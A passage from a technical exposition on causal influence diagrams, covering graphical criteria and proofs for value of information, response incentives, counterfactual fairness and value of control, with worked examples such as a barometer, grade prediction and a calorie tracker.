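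Whether seeing $Z$ helps the agent depends on the function at the collider. Suppose that $W$ is 1 only when $Z$ and $V$ are both 1. An agent who sees only $W$ can choose $D = W$, which is right in every case except $Z = 0$, $V = 1$, for an expected payoff of 0.75. Now let the agent see $Z$ as well. If $Z = 1$, then $W = V$ and the agent is always right. If $Z = 0$, then $W$ is 0 whatever $V$ is, and the agent is right half the time. The expected payoff is again 0.75, so seeing $Z$ doesn't raise it, even though $Z$ gives information about $V$ given $W$. The exclusive-or avoids this problem because $W$ gives no information about $V$ until the agent also knows $Z$.

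An info path with $m$ colliders has the form

$$X \dashleftarrow S_0 \dashrightarrow C_1 \dashleftarrow S_1 \dashrightarrow C_2 \dashleftarrow \cdots \dashrightarrow C_m \dashleftarrow S_m \dashrightarrow U,$$

where $S_0, \dots, S_m$ are the sources and $C_1, \dots, C_m$ the colliders. Again, $X$ may itself be $S_0$. Let the sources be independent fair bits, let each collider be the exclusive-or of the sources on either side, $C_i = S_{i-1} \oplus S_i$, and let the payoff be 1 if $D = S_m$ and 0 otherwise. For now, suppose that the agent observes every collider. Since $X$ copies $S_0$, combining all the observations gives

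$$X \oplus C_1 \oplus C_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus C_m = S_0 \oplus (S_0 \oplus S_1) \oplus (S_1 \oplus S_2) \oplus \cdots \oplus (S_{m-1} \oplus S_m) = S_m,$$

because every source except $S_m$ appears twice and cancels. An agent who chooses this value for $D$ always earns 1. For instance, if the three sources of a path with two colliders are 1, 0 and 0, the agent sees $X = 1$, $C_1 = 1$ and $C_2 = 0$, and works out that $S_2 = 1 \oplus 1 \oplus 0 = 0$.

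Without $X$, the agent knows only whether each source equals the next. For example, the source values 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1 produce the same collider values. In general, flipping every source leaves every collider unchanged, so each set of collider values fits exactly two sequences of sources, which are equally likely and have opposite values of $S_m$. The agent is therefore right half the time whatever it does, so $X$ is again worth 0.5.

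### Hidden colliders and overlapping paths

On some info paths, the agent observes only a descendant of a collider. We then choose a directed path from each unobserved collider to an observation, ending at the first one it reaches, and let every node on this branch copy the collider, so that the agent sees the collider's value at the end of the branch. The definition of an info path also conditions on the decision, but this adds no new case because any directed path from a collider to $D$ passes through an observation.

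The construction assigns one job to each node, so it could fail if two of the paths shared a node, which could happen in three ways.

**If the info path meets the control path before $U$**, let $Y$ be the first node on the info path, counting from $X$, that is also on the control path. From $Y$ onward, let both paths follow the control path to $U$. The info path stays active because the new stretch follows the arrows and the agent cannot observe its nodes, which are all descendants of $D$. The comparison now takes place at $Y$ instead of $U$. $Y$ is 1 if the two incoming values match and 0 otherwise, and the nodes after it copy the result.

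**Two branches meet.** Suppose that the colliders $C_1$ and $C_2$ are both unobserved and both have arrows to a single observation $O$. One solution, in Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper, is to let $O$ hold a pair of values, one from each collider. Their 2021 paper instead changes the info path. The original path contains the stretch $S_0 \dashrightarrow C_1 \dashleftarrow S_1 \dashrightarrow C_2 \dashleftarrow S_2$, and the new one goes through the meeting point:

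$$S_0 \dashrightarrow C_1 \to O \leftarrow C_2 \dashleftarrow S_2.$$

Now $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the middle nodes of chains, so they copy $S_0$ and $S_2$. The only collider is $O$. The model sets $O = S_0 \oplus S_2$ and no longer uses $S_1$.

**A branch runs back into the info path.** Suppose the branch from a collider $C_i$ meets the info path at some other node $N$. The info path can then follow the branch between $C_i$ and $N$, skipping its original stretch between them. This turns $C_i$ into the middle of a chain. $N$ may become a collider instead, but only if the skipped stretch contained another collider. If it did not, $N$ would be both an ancestor and a descendant of $C_i$, which is impossible in an acyclic graph. If $N$ is $X$, the new info path starts by running backwards from $X$ to $C_i$.

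Each of these changes to a branch reduces the number of colliders on the info path, so the process must end. Equivalently, we can start with an info path that has as few colliders as possible, so neither kind of branch overlap can occur. A branch can't meet the control path either, because every node on a branch is an observation or an ancestor of one, while every node on the control path after $D$ is a descendant of $D$.

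The complete model is then as follows, with $Y$ equal to $U$ if the info and control paths meet only at the end:

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| Each source $S_i$ | An independent fair bit |
| Each collider $C_i$ | The exclusive-or of the two values that reach it along the info path |
| $Y$, where the info path and control path meet | 1 if the two incoming values match, otherwise 0 |
| Any other chance or utility node on the chosen paths | A copy of its predecessor |
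| Every node off the chosen paths | 0 |

Every observation other than $X$ is now either constant or a copy of a collider. The calculation for observed colliders therefore applies, and observing $X$ is worth exactly 0.5 for a graph of any size.

Some authors draw a two-headed arrow between two variables to stand for a common cause that the graph leaves out. Carey and colleagues explain that the proof extends to such graphs. One draws the common cause as an ordinary node, builds the model, and then averages over that node's values to remove it.

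### The same proof with multiplication

Everitt and colleagues' 2021 proof uses the values $-1$ and $1$ instead of bits. Replacing 0 with $1$ and 1 with $-1$ turns the exclusive-or into multiplication, since the product of two such numbers is $1$ if they are equal and $-1$ if they differ. Each source is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, each collider is $C_i = S_{i-1} \cdot S_i$, and the payoff is $U = D \cdot S_m$. Writing $O_i$ for the observation at the end of the branch from $C_i$, the optimal policy is

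$$D = X \cdot O_1 \cdot O_2 \cdots O_m = S_m,$$

which gives a payoff of $S_m \cdot S_m = 1$. In the case with one collider, if $Z = 1$ and $V = -1$, then $W = -1$. The agent chooses $D = Z \cdot W = -1$ and earns $(-1)(-1) = 1$.

The products $O_i$ show where the sign changes along the sequence of sources, but not which sign the sequence starts with. Without $X$, the decision is therefore independent of $S_m$, and

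$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \mathbb{E}[D] \cdot \mathbb{E}[S_m] = \mathbb{E}[D] \cdot 0 = 0.$$

The value of $X$ is $1 - 0 = 1$ in this version instead of 0.5. The difference is only in scale and arises because a wrong guess now gives a utility of $-1$ instead of 0.

The 2019 paper calculates the two expected utilities directly. The 2021 paper reaches the same result by showing that every optimal policy in the model depends on $X$. This proves that $X$ has value, because a policy that achieved the same maximum without the link $X \to D$ would be an optimal policy that ignores $X$.

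### Independent proofs

Everitt and colleagues describe their completeness proof as the first correct one. They also say the result was discovered independently in two 2020 papers, after their own 2019 preprint appeared.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) states the result for imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's behaviour without seeing the expert's reward. The learner may also lack some of the expert's observations. It can still match the expert's distribution of rewards in every model on the graph if and only if some set of its own observations d-separates the action from the reward after one removes all arrows out of the action. Removing these arrows eliminates the control paths, so any active path that remains links the reward to something the expert used in choosing the action.

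Their main example is a learner that studies drone footage of highway traffic. The footage shows the speeds and positions of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver could see. In their model, in this section's notation, the footage $Z$ and a hidden variable $H$ are independent fair bits, the tail light is $L = Z \oplus H$, and the reward is $D \oplus Z \oplus L$. Since $Z \oplus L = H$, the reward is 1 exactly when the action $D$ differs from $H$. The driver sees both $Z$ and $L$, so can work out $H$ and always earn 1. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a learner that matches how often the driver takes each action for each $Z$ earns 0.5 on average. No policy based on $Z$ alone does better, because $Z$ gives no information about $H$. Seeing the tail light would therefore be worth 0.5 to the learner, for the same reason that the key is worth 0.5 to someone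 who holds the encrypted message.

In another of their examples, the expert sees a hidden fair bit and copies it, the action determines an intermediate variable, and the reward is 1 if that variable matches the hidden bit. This is the matching game with one extra node on the control path. The expert earns 1, while a learner who can't see the bit averages 0.5 under any policy.

The other paper is Lee and Bareinboim's *Characterizing optimal mixed policies* (2020). According to Carey and colleagues, its proof also uses the matching game for info paths without colliders and the exclusive-or for info paths with colliders. The paper also gives a criterion for problems with several decisions.

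### The theorem

Together with the soundness proof, the construction settles the case of a single decision. Everitt and colleagues state the theorem for any variable $X$ that is not a descendant of $D$, whether or not the agent currently observes it. In terms of the original graph,

$$\text{the graph admits positive value of information for } X \iff X \not\perp \mathbf{U}_D \mid \{D\} \cup \mathrm{Pa}(D) \setminus \{X\}.$$

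Equivalently, a control path from $D$ and an info path from $X$ end at the same utility node. If the agent doesn't yet observe $X$, we add the link $X \to D$ and build the model on the new graph.

Therefore, no test based on the graph alone can rule out more observations than this test does without making mistakes. Any stricter test would reject some requisite observation, and the construction gives a model in which that observation is worth 0.5. The minimal reduction is also as small as the graph allows, since each remaining information link is needed in at least one model. The theorem doesn't guarantee a single model in which all the links are needed at once, because the construction starts from one observation and may set the others to a constant.

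An analyst who knows more than the graph shows can sometimes rule out value of information that the graph allows. If $U = X + D$, for example, observing $X$ doesn't help in choosing $D$, but a graph with a single utility node can't show this. Drawing the two terms as separate utility nodes, as with the bonus and the drink, removes the info path.

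## What the paths say about a particular agent

The theorem covers all the models on a graph, but an analyst usually cares about a particular agent, whose payoffs and probabilities define one model even if nobody has written the numbers down. If an observation has no info path, its value is zero in every model on the graph, including this agent's. If there is an info path, the observation has positive value in at least one model, but not necessarily this agent's.

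### A bonus that makes the observation worthless

Take the matching game again, with the arrows $X \to D$, $X \to U$ and $D \to U$. The agent sees a fair bit $X$, chooses 0 or 1, and earns 1 if $D = X$. Now add a bonus $b \geq 0$, which the agent earns whenever it chooses $D = 1$, whether or not the bits match. Each value of $b$ gives a different model on the same graph, with these payoffs:

| | $D = 0$ | $D = 1$ |
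|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 1 | $b$ |
| $X = 1$ | 0 | $1 + b$ |

If $X = 1$, the agent should choose $D = 1$ whatever the bonus. If $X = 0$, it has to give up either the match or the bonus, so it takes the larger of 1 and $b$. An agent that sees $X$ therefore earns $\tfrac12(1+b) + \tfrac12\max(1,b)$ on average. An agent that doesn't see $X$ expects $\tfrac12$ from $D = 0$ and $\tfrac12 + b$ from $D = 1$, so $D = 1$ is optimal. Subtracting gives

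$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = \tfrac12\max(1,b) - \tfrac12 b = \begin{cases} (1-b)/2 & \text{if } 0 \le b \le 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } b \ge 1.\end{cases}$$

The observation is worth 0.5 without a bonus, 0.25 with a bonus of 0.5, and nothing once the bonus reaches 1. At $b = 2$ the agent always takes the bonus and has no reason to observe $X$, although $X$ still determines whether it earns 2 or 3. An analyst who has only the graph can't distinguish this agent from one with no bonus.

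### Dependence is typical, but value need not be

One might expect a requisite observation to have some value in any realistic model, and cases like $b \geq 1$ to be flukes. The corresponding claim about statistical dependence is true. The 1995 paper *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 2013) calls a distribution *faithful* to a graph if it has only the independencies that d-separation implies. For a fixed graph and a finite set of values for each variable, Meek proves that the parameter settings with unfaithful distributions have measure zero. Drawing the probabilities at random from a smooth distribution therefore gives a faithful model with probability one.

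The proof uses the fact that an extra independence requires the parameters to satisfy polynomial equations. The solutions of such an equation have zero volume unless it holds for all parameter values. For example, with a single arrow $A \to C$ between two-valued variables, $C$ is independent of $A$ only if $P(C{=}1 \mid A{=}0)$ and $P(C{=}1 \mid A{=}1)$ are equal. If we plot these two probabilities against each other, the possible models fill a square and the independent ones lie on its diagonal, which has no area.

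*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) proves a similar result without restricting the variables to finitely many values. Among all distributions that fit a given graph, the faithful ones form an open and dense set, which means that a faithful distribution stays faithful under any small enough change, and every unfaithful one has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it. One of the paper's exceptions is a room where opening a window makes the thermostat turn up the heating by exactly enough to offset the cold air, so the window has no net effect on the temperature.

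Zero value of information doesn't require such a perfect balance. In the bonus game with $b = 2$, $D = 1$ is better than $D = 0$ by 1 when $X = 0$ and by 3 when $X = 1$. If we change each of the four payoffs by any amount less than 0.5 and give $X$ any probabilities we like, $D = 1$ is still better in both cases. $X$ therefore has zero value of information throughout a whole region of the parameter space. If we draw the four payoffs independently from one continuous distribution, the same option is best for both values of $X$ half the time, so $X$ has zero value of information in half of these models, even though the payoff depends on $X$ in practically all of them.

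Dependence disappears only when certain quantities are exactly equal, but value disappears whenever one option is at least as good as the rest in every case. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, state the condition in terms of beliefs. Information has zero value exactly when some option that is optimal beforehand remains optimal after every possible result.

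Their example has two possible states of the world. Leaving out an option that never pays anything, the agent can choose between payoffs of 3 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, 2 in both states, or 0 in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2. If $p$ is the probability of state 2, these options have expected payoffs of $3(1-p)$, 2 and $2.5p$, so the safe option is best for $p$ between 1/3 and 4/5. Suppose the agent starts at $p = 0.5$ and can consult a test that is equally accurate in both states:

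| Accuracy of the test | $p$ after each result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 or 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

A test that is right 60% of the time is evidence about the state and has an info path, but the agent will choose the safe option whatever the result.

De Lara and Gossner also show that information has the most influence when the agent is undecided between several options. The agent in the matching game is undecided in this way, because without $X$ both choices are equally good. The game is enough for a completeness proof, which needs only one favourable model, but it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary agent would gain from information.

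In the matching game, $X$ also stays valuable under any small enough change to the probabilities and payoffs, because the best expected utility with and without the observation varies continuously with them. On a graph with both paths, models with zero value and models with positive value each fill a region of the parameter space, and determining which region a given agent is in requires its actual probabilities and payoffs.

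### Size and price

The paths also don't determine how large a positive value is. In the exclusive-or game, where the agent sees $W = Z \oplus V$ and earns 1 for guessing $V$, seeing the key $Z$ as well was worth 0.5. That figure assumed $Z$ was a fair bit. Suppose instead that $Z$ is 1 with probability 0.9. An agent that sees only $W$ can assume $Z = 1$ and guess the opposite of $W$, which is right 90% of the time. Seeing $Z$ raises this to 100%, so the key is now worth only 0.1. If $Z$ is 1 with probability 0.999, the key is worth 0.001. Multiplying all the payoffs by a million would multiply these values by the same factor, again without changing the graph. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that their graphical criteria cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

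As a partial exception, the graph alone can rank some pairs of variables by the value of knowing them. Poh proves that if $X$ d-separates $Y$ from the payoff, and neither is a descendant of the decision, then perfect information about $X$ is worth at least as much as perfect information about $Y$. So for someone who has neither looked outside nor read the barometer, knowing the weather is worth at least as much as knowing the barometer reading. The ranking doesn't show how large the difference is, and both values could be zero. The method also leaves many pairs unranked. In an example of Poh's with seven chance variables, it orders only 6 of the 21 pairs.

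The definition of value treats observing as free, but in practice a test may cost money or take time. Poh subtracts the cost to get a net value. If the key in the exclusive-or game costs 0.2, an agent should buy it when $Z$ is a fair bit but not when $Z$ is 1 with probability 0.9, even though the key has an info path in both models. An observation with no info path, however, isn't worth buying at any price above zero.

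When the cost is in dollars, the agent's attitude to risk matters as well. Poh defines the value of perfect information as the most the agent would pay for it. Suppose an agent can win $100 by guessing a fair bit, and its utility is the square root of its winnings. Guessing without seeing the bit gives an expected utility of $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$. If the agent sees the bit first, it is sure to win, so it would pay up to $75 to see it, since $\sqrt{100 - 75} = 5$. A risk-neutral agent would pay at most $50.

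### What the analyst has to get right

A proof of zero value holds for every model on the graph, so it can fail only if the real situation isn't one of those models. The most obvious danger is a missing arrow, which can make a false proof look valid. Extra arrows into chance or utility nodes can't do this, because a model can let a node ignore one of its parents. They may, however, create an info path and so prevent the analyst from proving zero value.

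In the calorie system of Everitt and colleagues, the estimate of walking distance was worthless because it came from the step count alone. Suppose that the estimate also uses satellite positioning, so that physical activity affects it directly. The graph then needs an arrow from activity to the estimate, and this arrow creates an info path that the step count doesn't block:

$$\text{estimate} \leftarrow \text{activity} \to \text{fitness}.$$

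For example, suppose activity is high or low with equal probability, and the system scores 1 if its recommendation suits the activity level and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the step count indicates the right level with probability 0.8 and the estimate independently does so with probability 0.9. The system then scores 0.8 on average with the step count alone. With both, it does best to follow the estimate whenever the two disagree, and it scores 0.9 on average. Adding one arrow has therefore raised the most that the estimate can add to the average score from zero to at least 0.1.

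Data can help find missing arrows. Since unfaithful distributions are rare, a missing arrow between measured variables will almost always produce a dependence that the drawn graph rules out. Meek warns, however, that near violations of faithfulness matter when one learns from a sample, and a weak dependence is easy to mistake for none. A weak dependence also limits what the agent can gain. De Lara and Gossner prove that the value of information is at most the average distance by which it moves the agent's beliefs, times a constant that depends on the payoffs. If the payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and depend on a two-valued state, an observation that never moves the state's probability by more than 0.01 is worth at most 0.01.

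The choice of variables matters too, because the analyst can't ask about a variable that isn't in the graph. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right, ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75, and gets a payoff of 1 if it finds the cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The graph has three nodes, for the mouse's choice, its final position and its payoff. Going right gives an expected payoff of $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$.

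In this graph the cheese's location is only a number inside the payoff's distribution. If we give it its own node with an arrow into the payoff, it has an info path, and seeing the cheese is worth $0.75 - 0.7 = 0.05$. We can also add a node for whether the mouse will slip. The mouse can't observe its final position before choosing, but its choice doesn't affect whether it slips, so we can ask what foreseeing the slip would be worth. A mouse that knew in advance could always reach the right-hand side and earn 0.9, so the knowledge would be worth 0.2. Poh describes the general procedure, which rewrites an outcome of the decision as an exact function of the decision and a new variable that the decision doesn't affect.

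Both verdicts concern the best expected utility an agent could attain, which a real system may not reach. A badly trained system may rely on a worthless observation or neglect a valuable one. When options are equally good, even an optimal agent may rely on a worthless observation.

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. A thermostat on its own fails this test. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would behave as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Systems that learn from rewards usually fail too, because the training process adapts to its environment but the finished policy is frozen. If the tracker's maker adds satellite positioning after training the calorie system, the estimate becomes valuable, but the system will keep treating it as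 it did before. The analyst therefore needs the graph of the training environment to explain what a frozen policy does.

### How much of the graph a designer knows

Everitt and colleagues concede in their 2021 paper that the analyst must know the causal relationships. They argue that this is less of a problem for someone designing an agent, because these relationships "often follow directly from the design choices" for the agent and its objective.

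This answer works for some arrows. In Everitt and colleagues' example of a university that predicts students' grades, the designers decide what data the predictor receives, so they know the information links from gender and high school. They also decide how to score it, so they know that accuracy depends on the prediction and the grade. But the proof that gender is worthless to the predictor also requires that there be no arrow from gender to education or to the grade. Everitt and colleagues assume this about their hypothetical students, and the predictor's design can't make it true. If men and women from the same high schools got different grades on average, gender would have an info path, and a predictor trained for accuracy might do better by using it.

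The reply therefore covers the arrows at the agent's inputs and in its objective, and the rest only where the designers also built the environment, as in a simulation. For the other arrows, Kenton and colleagues propose experiments in which the experimenter changes how some part of the environment works, lets the agent adapt, and checks whether its decision rule changes. For example, if the probability that the cheese is on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. Under suitable assumptions, such experiments can recover the graph, including which nodes are decisions and which are payoffs. If the agent's policy is frozen, the experimenter would have to repeat the training in each altered environment.

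## Variables the agent must respond to, and variables it would gain by setting

The value of information concerns what an agent knows when it decides. The same graphs can also show whether an optimal agent would have to decide differently if someone changed a variable, and whether the agent would gain by choosing the rule that sets the variable. Everitt and colleagues call the first property a *response incentive* and the second the *value of control*. The graphical criteria for both use the minimal reduction, which is the graph without the links from nonrequisite observations.

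### Response incentives

Suppose the weather is wet, the barometer reads "wet", and the person takes the umbrella. We can't determine from the probabilities alone whether they would have taken it if the weather had been dry today, because a barometer that agrees with the weather 80% of the time could then have read either "wet" or "dry".

To answer such questions, we need a model in which each node is an exact function of its parents and its own random term, and all the random terms are independent. The barometer's random term could be whether it works today. It works and shows the weather with probability 0.8, and otherwise shows the opposite. Let $\varepsilon$ stand for the values of all the random terms. To find out what would have happened if $X$ had been $x$, we keep $\varepsilon$ fixed, replace the function for $X$ with the constant $x$, and recompute everything downstream. This replacement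 is an *intervention*, written $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$.

Let $D(\varepsilon)$ be the decision without an intervention on $X$, and let $D_x(\varepsilon)$ be the decision when $X$ is set to $x$. A policy *responds* to $X$ if $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$ for some value $x$ and some possible $\varepsilon$. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$.

In the original umbrella model, the only optimal policy is to follow the barometer. On a day when the barometer works, changing the weather changes the reading and therefore the decision, so there is a response incentive on the weather even though the person can't see it. If getting caught in the rain has a payoff of −9, the person always carries the umbrella, so there is no response incentive.

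A graph admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to $D$, which means $X$ must be a requisite observation or an ancestor of one. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) states this as three conditions: $X$ has a directed path to some observation, the decision has a control path to a utility node, and that observation has an info path to the same utility node.

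Soundness holds because some optimal policy uses only the requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to $D$, changing $X$ changes none of these observations, so this policy makes the same decision as before. This rules out the incentive, which requires every optimal policy to respond to $X$.

Completeness requires more than a model in which $X$ has value of information. In the cipher from the completeness proof, the key $Z$ is worth 0.5 to an agent that sees the encrypted message $W = Z \oplus V$, and the only optimal policy is $D = Z \oplus W$, which recovers $V$. But if someone flips the key, the encrypted message flips too, so the agent still recovers $V$ and its decision doesn't respond to the key.

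Everitt and colleagues avoid this by adding a third value, 0, to the version of the game that uses $-1$ and $1$. In that game, the first requisite observation on the directed path from $X$, called $Q$, carries the sign of a source $S_0$. The payoff is $D \cdot S_m$, and every optimal policy combines $Q$ with the other observations to make $D = S_m$.

Now let $X$ be 1, and let it multiply the signal at the node where the path from $X$ joins the stretch from $S_0$ to $Q$. This changes nothing as long as $X = 1$. But if someone sets $X$ to 0, $Q$ becomes 0 whatever $S_0$ was, and the agent has no information about the original sign of $S_m$. Its decision can no longer always equal that sign, so every optimal policy responds to $X$. If $X$ itself lies between $S_0$ and $Q$, it carries the signal, and setting it to 0 has the same effect. Choosing an info path with as few colliders as possible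 again avoids other overlaps.

### Race, gender and predicted grades

The grade-prediction system in Everitt and colleagues' example sees an applicant's gender and high school. The full graph also includes race, which the system doesn't see:

$$\text{race} \to \text{high school} \to \text{education} \to \text{grade} \to \text{accuracy} \leftarrow \text{prediction}.$$

Gender's only outgoing arrow goes to the prediction. The minimal reduction drops this link but keeps the one from high school to the prediction, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender. Race has no info path, however, because the observed high school blocks its only route to the grade, so a system that observes the school can't gain from also observing the applicant's race.

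For example, suppose there are two racial groups of equal size and two kinds of school. The first kind takes 70% of one group and 30% of the other. 80% of students from the first kind of school get high grades, compared with 20% from the second. The system predicts "high" or "low" and scores 1 if it is right. Its best policy is to predict "high" for applicants from the first kind of school and "low" for those from the second. This scores 0.8 on average, and knowing an applicant's race would not raise the score. But some applicants would have attended the other kind of school if they had belonged to the other group, and the system would then have predicted a different grade for them.

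Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the high school from the system's inputs. The prediction then can't respond to race, but race gains an info path because nothing blocks the route through school and education. In the example, someone from the first group gets a high grade with probability $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, and someone from the second with probability 0.38. Seeing race would therefore raise the best average score from 0.5 to 0.62.

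| The system sees | Best average score | Value of seeing race as well | Response incentive on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and high school | 0.8 | 0 | Yes |
| Gender only | 0.5 | 0.12 | No |

The redesign lowers accuracy by 0.3 here, and the resulting system would still use race if it had access to it. Everitt and colleagues warn that such a system may gain access indirectly, through an unanticipated correlation between race and some input, and they suggest checking the value of information to catch this early.

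### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, proposed a definition of fairness based on what would have happened to the same person with a different sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. Writing $o$ for the values of all the agent's observations, a policy $\pi$ is *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute $A$ if

$$P_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid o, a) = P_\pi(D = d \mid o, a)$$

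for every decision $d$, every pair of attribute values $a$ and $a'$, and every context $o$ that can occur together with $a$. To compute the left-hand side, we update the probabilities of the random terms on what we know about the person, change the attribute to $a'$, and recompute the decision.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) restates a lemma by Kusner and colleagues that a prediction is fair in this sense if it is a function only of variables that don't descend from the attribute. A decision can therefore be unfair only if the attribute is one of its ancestors. In the grade example, race and gender are both ancestors of the prediction, so a predictor could be unfair with respect to either. The lemma doesn't show whether an accurate predictor has to be unfair.

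Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair exactly when there is a response incentive on the attribute. One direction follows from the definition of a response incentive. If there is none, some optimal policy doesn't respond to the attribute, so changing the attribute never changes its decision, and the policy is fair.

For the other direction, suppose that some optimal policy is fair. If it is deterministic, it makes a single decision in each context, and fairness requires that decision to stay the same when the attribute changes, so the policy doesn't respond to the attribute. A randomised policy can be fair and still respond. For instance, a predictor could toss a fair coin and predict "high" on heads for one kind of school and on tails for the other. Every applicant has the same chance of a "high" prediction, but changing an applicant's school reverses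 the prediction for the same toss.

Everitt and colleagues replace such a policy with one that ranks the options in a fixed order and, in each context, takes the first one that the original policy ever uses there. The new policy is still optimal, because an optimal policy only randomises between equally good options. It also doesn't respond to the attribute. Suppose that changing the attribute can turn context $o$ into $o'$. By fairness, the original policy can't use an option in $o'$ that it never uses in $o$. The converse follows from changing the attribute back, provided that each value of the attribute can occur whatever its causes. The original policy therefore uses the same options in both contexts, so the new policy takes the same option in both.

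The theorem is about a particular model. At the graph level, if the minimal reduction has no directed path from the attribute to the decision, every model on that graph has a fair optimal policy. If there is such a path, at least one model, such as the one with the two kinds of school, has only unfair optimal policies.

The number of people an unfair policy affects can depend on assumptions that data on race and schools cannot test. Suppose each applicant has a random number from 1 to 10, and members of the first group attend the first kind of school if their number is at most 7. Members of the second group might attend it if their number is at most 3, or if it is at least 8. Either rule sends 30% of the second group to that kind of school. But changing applicants' race would change the kind of school attended by four in ten of them under the first rule, and by all of them under the second.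 Everitt and colleagues report in their 2019 paper that Dawid criticised exact functions for this reason. They also mention that Heckerman and Shachter objected by asking what it would mean to intervene on someone's sex at all.

Another objection is that the attribute may affect the decision through a variable that is a reasonable basis for the decision. Carey and colleagues (2020) give the hypothetical example of a system that predicts car accidents from an applicant's address and marital status. Race affects address, which affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen. Age affects accidents but is not an input to the system. Marital status affects none of these. The graph admits a response incentive only on race, and value of information only for age.

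They consider counting unfairness as incentivised only if an attribute meets both criteria. By that standard, race, age and marital status are not problems here. But this seems too lenient. The system would rate people as riskier for living where more accidents get recorded, even though they have no more accidents, and race partly determines who lives there. Applying both criteria doesn't settle whether address is a legitimate basis for the prediction, which is a moral question.

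Response incentives can also be desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers may want an AI system to have one on its shutdown button.

### The value of control

Everitt and colleagues trace the value of control to Shachter in 1986 and Matheson in 1990. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2010), describe it as the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable optimally. In utility terms, for any node $X$ other than the decision,

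$$\mathrm{VoC}(X) = \max_{\pi,\,g}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U \text{ with } X \text{ set by } g] \;-\; \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U].$$

Here $g$ is any new function that sets $X$ from its existing parents and its own random term. The agent picks $g$ and the policy together. The value of control is never negative, because the agent can keep the old function.

Shachter already knew in 1986 that $X$ must be an ancestor of a utility node. The exact criterion is slightly stricter. A graph admits positive value of control for $X$ exactly when the *minimal reduction* still has a directed path from $X$ to some payoff. (A utility node counts as having such a path to itself, since any agent would gain from setting its own payoff.)

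**Soundness.** Suppose the minimal reduction has no such path. Giving $X$ any new function $g$ doesn't change the graph, so some optimal policy under $g$ uses only requisite observations. Under this policy, $X$ can affect the payoffs only along the arrows of the minimal reduction, so it doesn't affect them. The agent can go back to the original function for $X$, keep the policy, and earn the same expected utility. Therefore, no choice of $g$ does better than the best policy without control.

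To show completeness when the path avoids the decision, let $X$ be 0, let every later node on the path copy it, and let every other node be 0. The agent then earns 0 whatever it decides. If it can set $X$ to 1, it earns 1, so control of $X$ is worth 1.

**Completeness when the path runs through the decision.** Here $X$ is a requisite observation or an ancestor of one, and we can reuse the game from the response incentive proof, except that $X$ starts at 0 instead of 1. The signal from $S_0$ never reaches the agent, so its observations are independent of $S_m$ and no policy has an expected payoff above 0. Setting $X$ to 1 restores the signal and lets the agent earn 1 every time. If $X$ lies between $S_0$ and the observation, a constant 1 would carry no signal, so the agent makes $X$ copy its predecessor. Control is again worth 1, here because it improves the agent's information.

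Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper illustrates both reasons for control with the calorie system, which sees a step count and recommends a calorie intake. More physical activity would improve the user's fitness directly. A better step count would only help the system to make a better recommendation. Suppose that the system also knows the tracker's firmware, which affects how the tracker counts steps, and that the firmware depends on the skill of the tracker's designer. The graph then admits the following:

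| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Step count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skill of the designer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dirty gym clothes | Yes | No | No |
| Distance estimate based only on the step count | No | No | No |

Once the system knows the tracker's firmware, it learns nothing useful from the designer's skill, but a more skilled designer would have built a better tracker. Dirty gym clothes, by contrast, are evidence of exercise, but making them dirty doesn't make anyone fitter.

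Any variable that admits a response incentive, including those in the table, also admits value of control. A directed path from $X$ to the decision in the minimal reduction ends with a requisite link, so the decision has a control path, and joining the two paths gives a directed path from $X$ to a payoff. However, a variable can admit value of control without admitting a response incentive. In the grade system without access to high school, race has a directed path to accuracy through the grade, but none to the prediction.

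A variable can have value of control even if the agent cannot control it. Carey and colleagues (2020) note that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot cause it.

### Repairing the barometer or fixing its reading

The barometer affects the payoff only through the decision, so the person can gain from controlling it only by getting better information. In the original model, the best expected utility under different rules for the reading is as follows:

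| Rule for the barometer's reading | Best expected utility |
|---|---|
| Right with probability 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always the weather (repaired) | 1 |
| Always the opposite of the weather | 1 |
| Always "wet", or always "dry" | 0.5 |

The value of control is therefore $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. This is also the value of looking outside, since a repaired barometer shows what the person would see there. A barometer that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the person can reverse its reading.

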